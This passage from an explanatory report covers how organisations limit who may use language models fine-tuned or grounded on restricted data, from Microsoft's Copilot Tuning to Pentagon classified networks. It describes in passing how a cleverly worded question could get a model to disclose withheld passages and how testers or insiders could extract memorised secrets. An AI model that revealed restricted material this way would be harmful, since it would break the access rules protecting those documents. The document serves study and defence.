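Bhatt and colleagues report that Microsoft applies the fine-tuning rule in Copilot Tuning. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Microsoft (2025) announced the service in May 2025, with early access from June, as a way for companies to train models on their own data without writing code. A law firm, for example, could use it to draft documents in its own style. Customers needed at least 5,000 Copilot licences to qualify.

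Microsoft's original version combined the two ways of choosing documents and users. An employee selected files from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company documents, and named the security groups that would use the model. The software kept only the files that all of those groups could read, and suggested other groups that would let it include more of the selected files. At the example company, someone who named Finance and Sales and selected the merger plan would find the plan excluded. They could then either keep both groups or narrow the audience so that the model could train on the plan.

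Microsoft planned to start a public preview of Copilot Tuning in April 2026, according to itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning*, a copy of a Microsoft notice to administrators. In a later notice, reproduced in itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, Microsoft announced a pause in new tuning and said it would discard any run still unfinished on August 20, 2026. Models that customers had already tuned would keep working. Microsoft scheduled a preview of the replacement for September 2026 and its general release for December.

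Microsoft has kept the rule for a newer service. Ranveer Chandra, one of Bhatt's co-authors, introduced its private preview in Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (June 2026) and wrote that only people who could see the underlying data could access models built from it. One customer, the accounting firm EY, planned to give a tuned tax adviser to 75,000 employees. Under the rule, EY could train the adviser only on documents that all 75,000 may read. It would have to leave out a client file open to only one team, although retrieval could still supply that file to the team's members.

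Chandra also describes a system that keeps learning from its users' interactions, which makes the rule harder to apply. A conversation can include passages from a document that only one of the model's users is allowed to read. Before training on that conversation, the company would have to treat it as a new document with its own ACL, limited to people allowed to read everything in it.

Copilot Tuning can also use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to favour those with high scores. One use Microsoft lists is teaching a model to avoid retrieving from sensitive sources, such as documents tagged with ACLs. This training can supplement the strict check but cannot replace it, because the model may fail to avoid those sources when a request is unusual. Bhatt and colleagues reject this kind of probabilistic defence.

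### Permission changes after training

Copilot Tuning applies the rule on the day of training, but permissions keep changing afterward. It trains on a snapshot, a copy of the selected files that also records their ACLs at that moment. Microsoft explains in its guide for administrators that later changes to the originals do not alter the snapshot. Data-loss prevention policies do not apply to the snapshot, and neither do retention policies, which set how long to keep each file. In a notice reproduced by itelio, Microsoft calls the gap in data-loss prevention a "functional deviation" that administrators should know about.

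The snapshot lasts as long as the tuned assistant, up to two years, and deleting the assistant deletes both the snapshot and the model. A company whose policy is to destroy certain contracts after six months could therefore still have their text in a snapshot a year later, and traces of it in the weights. Microsoft advised customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data. This is sound advice, but it requires administrators to keep track of a copy that does not update automatically.

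When an employee loses access to a training document, she must also lose access to the model, but its weights can stay the same because the remaining users may still read everything it was trained on. If membership of the Finance group controls access to both the files and the model, for example, removing her from the group ends her access to both. If a manager instead removes her from the access control list of a single training document, Microsoft does not apply the change to the model automatically, and an administrator has to update the model's permissions separately.

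The harder case is a document that becomes more sensitive. Suppose the example company closes its contract templates to Sales. The model for Legal, Finance and Sales has already learned from them, so everyone in Sales must lose access to the model, but Legal and Finance can keep using it. If the company restricts the templates to two directors, none of the model's ordinary users can keep it. The company can then withdraw the model or train a replacement without the templates, since removing their influence from the existing weights is much harder.

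The more documents a model learns from, the more often this will happen. If each document independently had a 0.1% chance per month of a change that excluded some current user, a model trained on 5,000 documents would have a 99% chance of at least one such change in any given month (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). In practice, permissions change in batches, often for a whole folder at once, so fewer months would be affected. Still, an administrator who checked the permissions of a model trained on thousands of documents only once a year would probably leave it open to people who should no longer have access.

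While Copilot Tuning was paused, from August 20 until its replacement opened, customers could restrict or delete a tuned model, but they could not use the service to retrain it with the newly restricted document removed.

A new group can start using the model without retraining if its members may read every training document. Microsoft lets the owner of a tuned assistant change who can use it at any time, but does not state whether the software checks new users against the documents' ACLs. Such a check would have to use the current ACL of every training document, because the ACLs in the snapshot would admit people who have lost access to a document since training.

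Companies can avoid some of this work by choosing stable documents. Microsoft recommends fine-tuning for well-defined, repetitive tasks that rely on fixed material or a particular style, and retrieval for information that changes daily. The same rule makes sense for permissions. Contract templates that the same departments have been able to read for years are good candidates for training, while a merger plan whose readers change every week is better left to retrieval.

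### When the access lists are wrong

The rule is only as reliable as the ACLs, and many ACLs are wrong. Employees share a folder with the whole company to save time, or forget to remove a team's access when a project ends. These mistakes may do little harm while nobody knows the files exist, but an assistant that searches everything a user may read can find them. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 report that customers had found Copilot could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering" and describes the AI as wandering across SharePoint.

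Fine-tuning can make such a mistake worse. Suppose someone at the example company accidentally opens the pay policy to all four groups. The largest biclique still consists of Legal, Finance and Sales, but their training documents now include the pay policy, which raises its size from 9 to 12. Because the method favours widely readable documents, it tends to include files that are widely readable only by mistake. Correcting the ACL would be enough with retrieval, but it would not remove the pay policy from the weights of a model already trained on it.

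Mistakenly leaving a group off an ACL is safe, but it can deny that group the model. If someone leaves Sales off the handbook's ACL, the biclique for Legal, Finance and Sales shrinks to two documents and a size of 6. The method then selects the biclique for Legal and Finance, which has a size of 8, and Sales loses the model.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that ACLs can be incorrect and write that companies must detect and correct the errors. They cite earlier software that looks for suspicious permissions but do not include such a check in their method. Researchers on Microsoft's *FineACL*, the project behind the rule, are also studying how attackers can extract training data when administrators set ACLs incorrectly.

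A defender of the rule can reply that a wrong ACL is a fault in the company's file permissions, since anyone it admits could already open the file directly. The formal guarantee does hold, because the model gives users nothing that the ACLs deny them. But the guarantee doesn't cover access granted by mistake, and a file that nobody finds is less exposed than a model that hundreds of people question every day. This is a reason to check permissions before training, not to replace the rule with filters, which couldn't determine what the company meant to allow either. The owners of the selected documents could confirm each ACL, which is a much smaller job than auditing every file the company holds.

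## Models on classified networks that read secrets without being trained on them

American defence and intelligence agencies have so far mostly not trained models on secrets, so they have not had to decide who may use such a model. Typically, a commercial model with fixed weights runs on a closed network, and a search program gives it classified documents only when a user asks a question. The weights contain only what the model learned in the vendor's training elsewhere, so anyone on the network may use it. The network keeps out people without the right clearance, and the search program must withhold files that a cleared user has no need to see.

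### A separate network for each level

The Department of Defense assigns cloud services to impact levels according to how sensitive their data is and how much harm its loss would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out the conditions for each level in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because DISA merged them into levels 2 and 4, as Rice (2018) explains in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*.

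| Impact level | Information | Main connection | Who may share the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | Internet | Anyone, including the public |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network | Government bodies and some commercial customers |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet | Federal bodies only |
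| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the department's Secret network | Federal bodies only, on equipment reserved for Secret work |

Controlled unclassified information is material that the government must protect by law or policy although it isn't classified.

The biggest change comes at IL6, where a provider must build a separate copy of its service, with its own storage and management systems, in a building approved for classified work. DISA expects this to be an exact or close copy of the commercial service, so agencies can use much the same software as other customers. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes such a service as a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's version, Azure Government Secret.

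This separation has the same effect as the old ban on writing down. A vendor can carry a new model up to SIPRNet from a less sensitive network, but nothing on SIPRNet may go the other way without review. The vendor therefore can't train its next public model on analysts' questions and corrections.

Officials and journalists also refer to IL7, which DISA's guide does not define. The guide covers information only up to Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. DISA removed an earlier edition's section on cloud services above Secret "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes IL7 as supporting "highly restricted data", while the German broadcaster DW reported that IL6 and IL7 both handle information up to Secret. These accounts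 leave unclear which clearance someone needs to use a model at IL7.

Separate networks enforce classification levels, but not need-to-know within a level. DISA lets Secret projects from many organisations share one IL6 cloud with only software separating them. This resembles the 1980s security mode called system high, in which every user is cleared for everything but does not need to know all of it. If engineers trained one model on all the files in that cloud, a logistics officer could use it to learn about another organisation's operation. A model with no secrets in its weights avoids this problem, as long as something else controls which files it reads for each person.

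### From one isolated model to several suppliers

In May 2024 Microsoft started running a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no connection to the internet. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the work had taken 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them, which would keep it "clean" of secret information. The agencies still had to test and accredit the service.

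Chappell estimated that about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. If Microsoft had trained it on intelligence reports, the rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed would have allowed only reports that all 10,000 people were authorised to read. Because agencies divide their work into compartments, the rule would probably have excluded the most useful reports. With retrieval, all 10,000 people can share the model while each reads different reports.

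Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network. German (2026) reports in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that it did this through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which provided the secure platform and the cloud. Anthropic also developed Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Google could use its own isolated cloud, which gained IL6 authorisation in May 2025 and already had Top Secret accreditation, according to Palmer (2025), a Google vice president.

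After a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon began moving its classified work to other suppliers. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models in classified environments. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety software around them, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

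The vendor's staff need clearances because they can also read secrets. An engineer who examines a conversation on a Secret network to find out why a safety filter blocked it will see whatever the analyst and the search program put into it. Having a clearance doesn't mean the engineer needs to know those details, so the operator has to control access to conversations as well as documents. The contract language that OpenAI published covers surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions, but doesn't mention training on the department's data.

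In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In the release, the department promises faster analysis and better decisions but does not explain how classified documents will reach the models or whether the companies may adjust the weights, so the eight may not all follow the design that Chappell described in 2024.

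For unclassified work, the department has a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Almost 1.7 million people had used it by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In February, OpenAI promised a custom version of ChatGPT for the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). It arrived on August 31, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for IL5, so staff can use them for sensitive material but not for classified documents. An official had earlier spoken of extending the platform to IL6 and IL7.

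By September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, according to its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who expected to finish by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also described soldiers using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, a military analysis system run by Palantir. Having several suppliers makes it more convenient to leave a model's weights fixed. An agency that keeps its secrets in a document library can connect a different model to the same library, but if it trained those secrets into one company's model, it would have to repeat the training on the next company's.

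### How the search program limits what each user can read

German explains the method with an analyst who works on Iraq. She asks an AI assistant for the latest number of US warships in the Persian Gulf. Recent classified reports contain the answer, but the model has never trained on them. A system that respects her access rights would proceed as follows:

1. It confirms who she is and looks up her clearance, her compartments and the projects she works on. German's example takes this step for granted and mentions only that she has clearance for a particular library of documents. The Defense Department's usual proof of identity is the Common Access Card, which GenAI.mil also uses.
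2. The search program looks for relevant passages, but only in the libraries she may read. Each library is a vector database, in which software has turned every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program does the same to her question and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
3. The program adds these passages to the model's input along with her question. The model, which runs on secure servers, writes an answer from them.
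4. When she finishes, the system deletes her questions and the answers. German writes that operators "often" set up their systems this way, so it isn't a fixed part of the design.

If the analyst asks about secret agents in China, the search finds nothing because her library contains no reports about them. The model's training data didn't contain any either.

The search program has to check permissions before it ranks the results. Suppose a user may not read eight of the ten passages closest to her question. If the program ranks first and then removes closed passages, she gets only two, and she may infer from the shortfall that there is closed material on the subject. If it removes closed passages first, she gets the ten best passages she is allowed to read. Giving the model the original ten and instructing it not to mention the eight closed ones would be worse still, because a cleverly worded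 question might get it to reveal them.

With the check in the right place, this design comes close to non-interference. The analyst's answer depends on the model's weights, her question, the passages and some random numbers. None of these depends on a report that is closed to her, so changing that report would not change her answer. Engineers can still break this property by accident. For example, a program might weight a word by how rare it is across all the libraries, including the closed ones. A closed report could then affect which open passages the program ranks highest.

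The vector database needs protection too, because its numbers come from classified text. But it has a separate entry for each passage, so an administrator can restrict or delete one entry without affecting the rest. This helps after a spill, when classified information reaches a system not authorised to hold it. DISA wants the department to hold the encryption keys to its stored data so that officials can make a document unreadable by destroying its key, without the cloud provider's help. This works for a single document only if each key covers a small amount of data, and officials must also remove the document's entries from the database. The same method doesn't work for a model's weights, because no key covers only the numbers that one document influenced.

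Agencies can keep the material in separate libraries or in a single index. In German's example, each subject has its own library, so a mistake in one search is less likely to expose another subject. But an analyst who works on both Iraq and Iran may need an answer that draws on two libraries. Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions prefers a single index that checks the attributes of each document and user, because separate stores can lose context and are harder to run. However, one faulty filter could expose every subject in a single index. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, summarises Wilcom's proposal and reports that the Air Force is pursuing multilevel security, the most demanding of the four modes from the 1980s.

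### Evidence for the vendors' claims

Most public descriptions of these systems come from companies that sell them. Chappell claimed that Microsoft's GPT-4 could not learn from files, but the intelligence agencies had not yet accredited the service. The warning in German's article that compartmentalisation "goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant holds all of an agency's secrets came from Brian Raymond, who runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for retrieval. Ask Sage, also in the article, sells an interface for querying users' own restricted data without the model learning it. It had 14,000 subscribing teams in 27 government agencies, which is evidence of demand for the product but not that its access checks work.

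The claim that these models read secrets without being trained on them is easy to believe, because retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. For a model to learn a secret it had read, someone would have to save the conversation and use it in later training. Outsiders therefore have to trust the operator's handling of records. DISA requires cloud providers to keep certain audit logs for a set period, so deleting a chat session may not remove every trace of it. Any log that contains a classified question or answer needs the same restrictions as the session itself.

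Government approval provides some independent evidence of security. DISA first assesses the cloud service, and then an official responsible for the project decides whether to accept the remaining risk and allow its use. The official's decision matters more for retrieval, because a service with IL6 approval has met the conditions for holding Secret data but can still host a search program that ignores need-to-know. Testers could check the program by planting a distinctive sentence in a restricted report and asking for it from an account without access to that report.

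### Rules on training with government data

DISA's guide gives cloud providers no rights to the Defense Department's data. They may use it only as their contract specifies, and they may not "data mine" the department's emails, files or databases for other purposes. The rules apply to data at every level from public to Secret. A provider that trained its commercial model on military emails without permission would break these rules, but a contract could permit training.

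Civilian agencies have a more specific rule. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies that their AI contracts must permanently bar vendors from using the non-public data an agency enters, or the model's output, to further train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents. Vendors may keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo's date of April 3, 2025.

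The memo does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI in national security systems. DISA classes IL6 systems as national security systems, so the memo's explicit ban does not apply to the networks that hold the most sensitive data. The limits on those networks come mainly from DISA's conditions, the contracts and the classification rules. Even where the memo applies, it bars training only for public or commercial models, so an agency could have a vendor fine-tune a private model for its own staff without making an exception.

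The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has proposed stricter terms. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited using government data for training, even if an AI platform's normal policies allowed it, according to an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. The firm says that a model fine-tuned on government data under a contract would belong to the government, while the contractor would keep only the base model. This would stop a company from selling another customer a model that had learned from an agency's files.

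On June 17, 2026, GSA published a revised version of its proposed clause on AI data safeguarding, focused on language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

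These rules mainly protect the government from its suppliers. They do not specify which of an agency's own employees may use a model trained on its data. Suppose an agency owned a model fine-tuned on all its personnel files and never let the vendor reuse it. The agency could comply with Vought's memo and still give the model to 5,000 employees who have no right to read those files.

### Where retrieval falls short

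Retrieval depends on accurate labels and permissions. Wilcom warns that a search program that does not strictly enforce classification can cause a spill by fetching a document the analyst has no clearance for. Splitting documents into passages can also lead to mistakes, because a Secret report may contain many unclassified paragraphs. Software that gives every passage the label of the whole report hides those paragraphs from people who could use them, while software that relies on the paragraph markings can expose a secret if it misreads a marking.

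Even when every passage is labeled correctly, the answer may need a higher label than any of them. An analyst may be allowed to read one report about a ship's fuel deliveries and another about its repairs, and the model may work out from the two when the ship will sail. Officials might classify that date higher than either report, so the highest label among the passages is only a minimum for the answer. On a Secret network, an answer that should be Top Secret would be a spill.

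A model can also read only a limited amount at once. If its input holds 500,000 words and a library contains 100,000 reports of 1,000 words each, the model can read at most 500 reports at a time, or 0.5% of the library. That is enough for counting warships, because a few recent reports contain the number, but it is a poor basis for finding a pattern spread over ten years of reports, where no single passage looks relevant. An assistant can run many searches and take notes between them, but it may still miss a report that uses an unfamiliar codename for the subject.

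The last limitation is that retrieval gives a model information without improving its skills. Analysts learn over the years which kinds of source tend to exaggerate and what a routine military exercise looks like. A model with fixed weights can read a manual on these subjects, but its next session starts from the same weights. Treutlein and colleagues' models inferred hidden facts much better after fine-tuning than from examples in the prompt, though the difference may now be smaller because newer models can read far longer prompts. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as a "Catch-22", since a model that has learned enough to be useful also knows too much to be shared. The Pentagon has discussed training models on classified data despite that risk.

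## The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data

On March 17, 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, describes this as the first known sign that developers such as OpenAI might train language models directly on classified material. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. The new plan would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into a model's weights, where no search program could check a user's access rights before the model used them.

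### Training a copy in an accredited data centre

Engineers would train a copy of a company's model on the secret data in a data centre accredited for classified projects. Only the copy's weights would change, so the company's commercial products would not be trained on the data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, as the likely companies because both had recently signed agreements with the department.

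Owning the data doesn't settle who owns the model trained on it, and a company that kept a copy of the model would also keep any data the model had memorised. Limiting access to the data isn't enough either, because an engineer who never opens a classified file could extract passages from it while testing the model. Under the strict rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed, she could query the model only if she had permission to read every document it was trained on.

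Before using classified data, the department planned to test how well models performed after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. This could show whether the extra training is worthwhile, but it would reveal little about leaks, because everyone in the department may see commercial images. Testers could also check for leaks by planting invented secrets in the data, assigning each one to a mock compartment and asking people outside that compartment to extract it. A high success rate would be a clear sign that the model leaks, although a low one would not prove it safe.

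### Military versions, but no public sign of training on secrets

As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that training on classified data had begun. The agreements the department announced with eight companies in May concern deploying models on classified networks. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT, which opened in August, is for controlled unclassified information. Vincent describes the models on that platform as "government-tuned", but a company can tune a model's tone or refusals without training it on any government documents.

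In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon. The Intercept obtained the contracts through a lawsuit and reported on them in September 2026. They show that the department wanted more than off-the-shelf software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes a passage, found in all four, about expected "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies could receive benchmark datasets for military uses and briefings on operations and threats. A February 2026 amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands.

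The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one version of OpenAI's contract lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", where "Mission Models" are models designed for national security. OpenAI and the department say this version was a draft, and that they removed its request for "minimal refusal rates" before signing. The version signed on February 27 has the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

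"Refinement" could mean fine-tuning on classified reports, fine-tuning on unclassified examples, or changing which requests the model refuses. A benchmark dataset is normally used to test a model, not train it. The contracts therefore show that the department wanted specialised models and was willing to share sensitive information with their developers, but not that any model has learned classified information.

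### What a model could learn from secrets

Engadget explains that models trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. Image analysis is probably the most convincing case for this training. An experienced analyst may recognise a missile launcher under a tarpaulin from its proportions, the tracks behind it and the way its crew has parked. She could not write down everything she notices, so there are no complete instructions for a search program to retrieve. A model could learn some of this skill from thousands of images that analysts have labelled.

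Training might also help a model connect a new report to old ones. Suppose a company in today's shipping report sold parts to a weapons programme fifteen years ago under another name. An analyst who doesn't know the old name can't search for it, and the old report may not resemble her question closely enough for retrieval to find it. A model trained on the whole archive might make the link, as the models that Treutlein and colleagues tested identified a city from its distances to other cities, scattered across their training data. It might also invent a link, so the analyst would still need to check the original reports.

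Officials also support the plan because they think keeping information in separate offices is harmful. The Department of War's January strategy (2026) lists operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work among America's advantages. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's components to catalogue their data at all classification levels. He also authorised the chief digital and AI office to direct the release of any of this data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who denies that office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Defense One (2026) describes the aim as making data centrally available for AI training and analysis. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth calling barriers to data sharing "operational risks".

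These arguments call for different training data. A model needs many good examples to learn to interpret images as an analyst does, and the department could choose examples that all the intended users may see. The image argument is therefore compatible with the strict rule, at least where enough such images exist. To connect reports held by separate offices, a model needs a combination of documents that few people may see. This argument conflicts directly with the rule, because some of the barriers between offices are compartments that officials created on purpose.

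### Leaks to outsiders and leaks between offices

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, described two risks to MIT Technology Review. One is that secrets reach the outside world. Keeping the model on a closed network largely prevents this, because the public can't query it. A spy could still steal the model's weights or smuggle out an answer, but agencies already face similar risks with their files.

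The other risk is that secrets leak through the model from one group to another inside the department. Mehta's example was the name of an operative. Suppose an intelligence office trains a model on its reports about a source in a foreign port, and the department offers the model to everyone on the network. A logistics planner who asks about the port might receive the source's name. The planner may have a Top Secret clearance and work on an approved computer, so the security controls at the edge of the network would not block the answer.

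Judging by the experiments with planted secrets, a model probably wouldn't reveal a name that appears in only one report. But the name of a source who has worked for years may appear in hundreds of reports, which makes extraction far more likely. Replacing the name with a codename would help only partly, because the model might still reveal where the source works, when he travels and which meetings he attends, and a reader could identify him from those details.

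Official guidance deals mainly with leaks to outsiders. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to environments not accredited for such information. It also distinguishes open systems, which may change as people use them, from closed ones, which change only when developers or administrators modify them. A model trained on secrets and then left fixed would count as closed, yet it could still give the operative's name to the planner. ISOO requires agencies to apply the existing rules on access to classified information, but it sets no specific rule for training.

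NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with cybersecurity agencies from four countries, recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input data. If "input data" includes the training documents, this matches the high-water mark. But a classification level alone would not protect the operative. A planner with a Top Secret clearance could read an answer marked Top Secret unless the label also named the compartment, and the planner may have read the answer before software adds that label.

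Emily Harding's "Catch-22" covers both a model that knows too much and one that knows too little to do its job. Brian Raymond's warning about compartments concerns only the first. He told German to imagine an analyst on Iraq asking for the real names of all the agency's sources in part of Asia. That can happen only if the agency trains one model on everything and gives it to every analyst. The strict rule would prevent this by denying the Iraq analyst that model, but she would then have no trained model unless the agency built another from documents she may read. Raymond's warning is a good reason to restrict such a model, but the restriction can lead to Harding's other problem, a model that knows too little.

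### One model per level, per compartment or for everyone

The department could divide its training data by classification level or by compartment, or it could train one shared model on everything. If it divides the data by level, engineers could use every document at a given level or only those open to everyone with the matching clearance.

| Option | Who could use it under the strict rule | What the department would lose |
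|---|---|---|
| One model per level, trained on everything at that level | People admitted to every compartment at that level who also need to know all of it | Almost all the users |
| One model per level, trained only on documents open to everyone cleared to that level | Everyone cleared to that level | Everything in compartments or limited by need-to-know |
| One model per compartment | People admitted to the compartment who may read all its training documents | Connections between compartments |
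| One shared model trained on everything | People authorised to see all of the department's secrets, if there are any | Almost all the users, or the compartments themselves if it ignores the rule |

A hypothetical agency shows how quickly the number of users falls. It has 10,000 analysts and 20 compartments. Each analyst belongs to three compartments and, for simplicity, may read everything in them.

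| Training data | Possible models | Average number of permitted users |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 compartments | 1 | 0 |
| No compartments | 1 | 10,000 |
| One compartment | 20 | 1,500 |
| Two compartments | 190 | 158 |
| Three compartments | 1,140 | 9 |

A model trained on exactly what one analyst may read would serve about nine people on average. The agency could avoid the expense of training so many models by building 20, one per compartment, and letting each analyst question the three she may use. But she would then have to connect their answers herself, which training on the whole archive was meant to do for her.

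Compartment models would also have less data to learn from. An office with a few hundred reports may not have enough examples to teach a model anything beyond their contents. The model might memorise those reports, but this would not break the rule because every user is allowed to read them. The engineers who train and test the model would also need access to the compartment, and each additional person could leak its contents.

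Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release, which would make a large number of models harder to maintain. An agency that built 20 compartment models and adopted four new base models a year would have to run 80 training jobs a year and test each result. The NSA and its partners say new testing is necessary whenever new data goes into a model. If the agency could not finish in time, its analysts would have to choose between an older model trained on their compartment's data and a newer one without that training.

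Training one model per classification level is simpler, but its usefulness depends on how much information is open to everyone cleared for that level. A Secret model might learn military vocabulary, report formats and common equipment from documents that anyone with a Secret clearance can see. The approach is less promising for IL7, "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems" (Breaking Defense, 2026), because much of the material on those systems is likely to be in compartments.

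A single shared model would cost less to train and could draw on all of the department's data. Hegseth's strategy describes GenAI.mil as a way to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". Under the strict rule, a model for all three million could not be trained on secrets, because many of them have no clearance. If the department trained one on secrets anyway, it would have to rely on the model to withhold them from users who aren't cleared to see them.

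The safest useful arrangement would probably be one model for each classification level, trained on documents that everyone at that level may read, with retrieval supplying the compartmented files. A separate model for a compartment would be worth building only for a large group with a skilled, repetitive task, such as examining one type of satellite image. This arrangement would leave many connections between offices undiscovered. Researchers have tried to reduce that loss by building models with parts that software can switch on or off for each user.

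### Training data needs accurate labels

All of these options depend on classification labels, because engineers would use the labels to decide which documents go into which model. If an official marks a Top Secret report as Secret, the report goes into the Secret model's training data, and everyone who uses that model can try to extract it. Marking a document too high keeps useful material out, so a harmless equipment manual marked Top Secret can't go into the Secret model even if many of its users need it.

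Even a very low rate of labeling errors is a problem in a large collection. If one document in 10,000 were labeled below its proper classification level, a training set of 50,000 documents would contain about five of them. Correcting the labels after training would not remove what the model had learned from those documents.

The department's current labels fall far short of this standard. In August 2026 the Air Force asked companies to propose a replacement for classification work that hundreds of officials do largely by hand. Its notice described high error rates, outdated documentation, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* reports that Winston Beauchamp, a former Air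 Force security director, had already urged the government to use AI to classify documents and to digitise its classification guides.

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of such a system. The department has six months to start a small deployment using the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Feinberg complained that existing procedures trap vital data in "stovepipes", meaning offices that do not share it. On November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way and that officials wanted to make the growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

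If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first ruling that information needs protection, and staff who later use the information copy its marking into their own documents. While a clerk who mislabels one report creates one bad training document, a mistake in ACME could put the wrong label on every report that repeats the information, and all of those reports could go into the same model.

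Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, and that most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from items the department released separately. A system that labels documents one at a time could miss secrets that can be pieced together from several documents in a training set.

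The best public measurement of AI labelling comes from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, by Gelbard and Hamilton, tested several programs on declassified government documents in 2025. A language model called DeBERTa identified just over 70% of the Top Secret ones. At that rate, it would give a lower label to nearly 300 of every 1,000 unmarked Top Secret reports. DeBERTa dates from 2020 and the training set was small, so current models would probably do better. The scans were also poor, and some of the apparent errors may have been mistakes in the officials' labels, which were uncertain.

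The department did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models the pilot would use. If engineers trained one of them on classified documents from every office, then under the strict rule only people cleared for all those documents could use the labelling tool. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest that future systems could use retrieval to look up the official classification guidelines. An agency could then give each official access only to the guidelines for their own programmes, and keep the secrets out of the tool's weights.

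## One model part per security domain: information flow control and FlexOlmo

A model made of separate parts can serve users with different rights if each part learns from one security domain and software switches off the parts a user isn't cleared for. Tiwari and colleagues worked out this idea for language models in 2023 and called it information flow control, an older term for rules on where data in a computer may go. The software in effect builds each user her own model from a public model and the parts she may use.

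### Non-interference in a trained model

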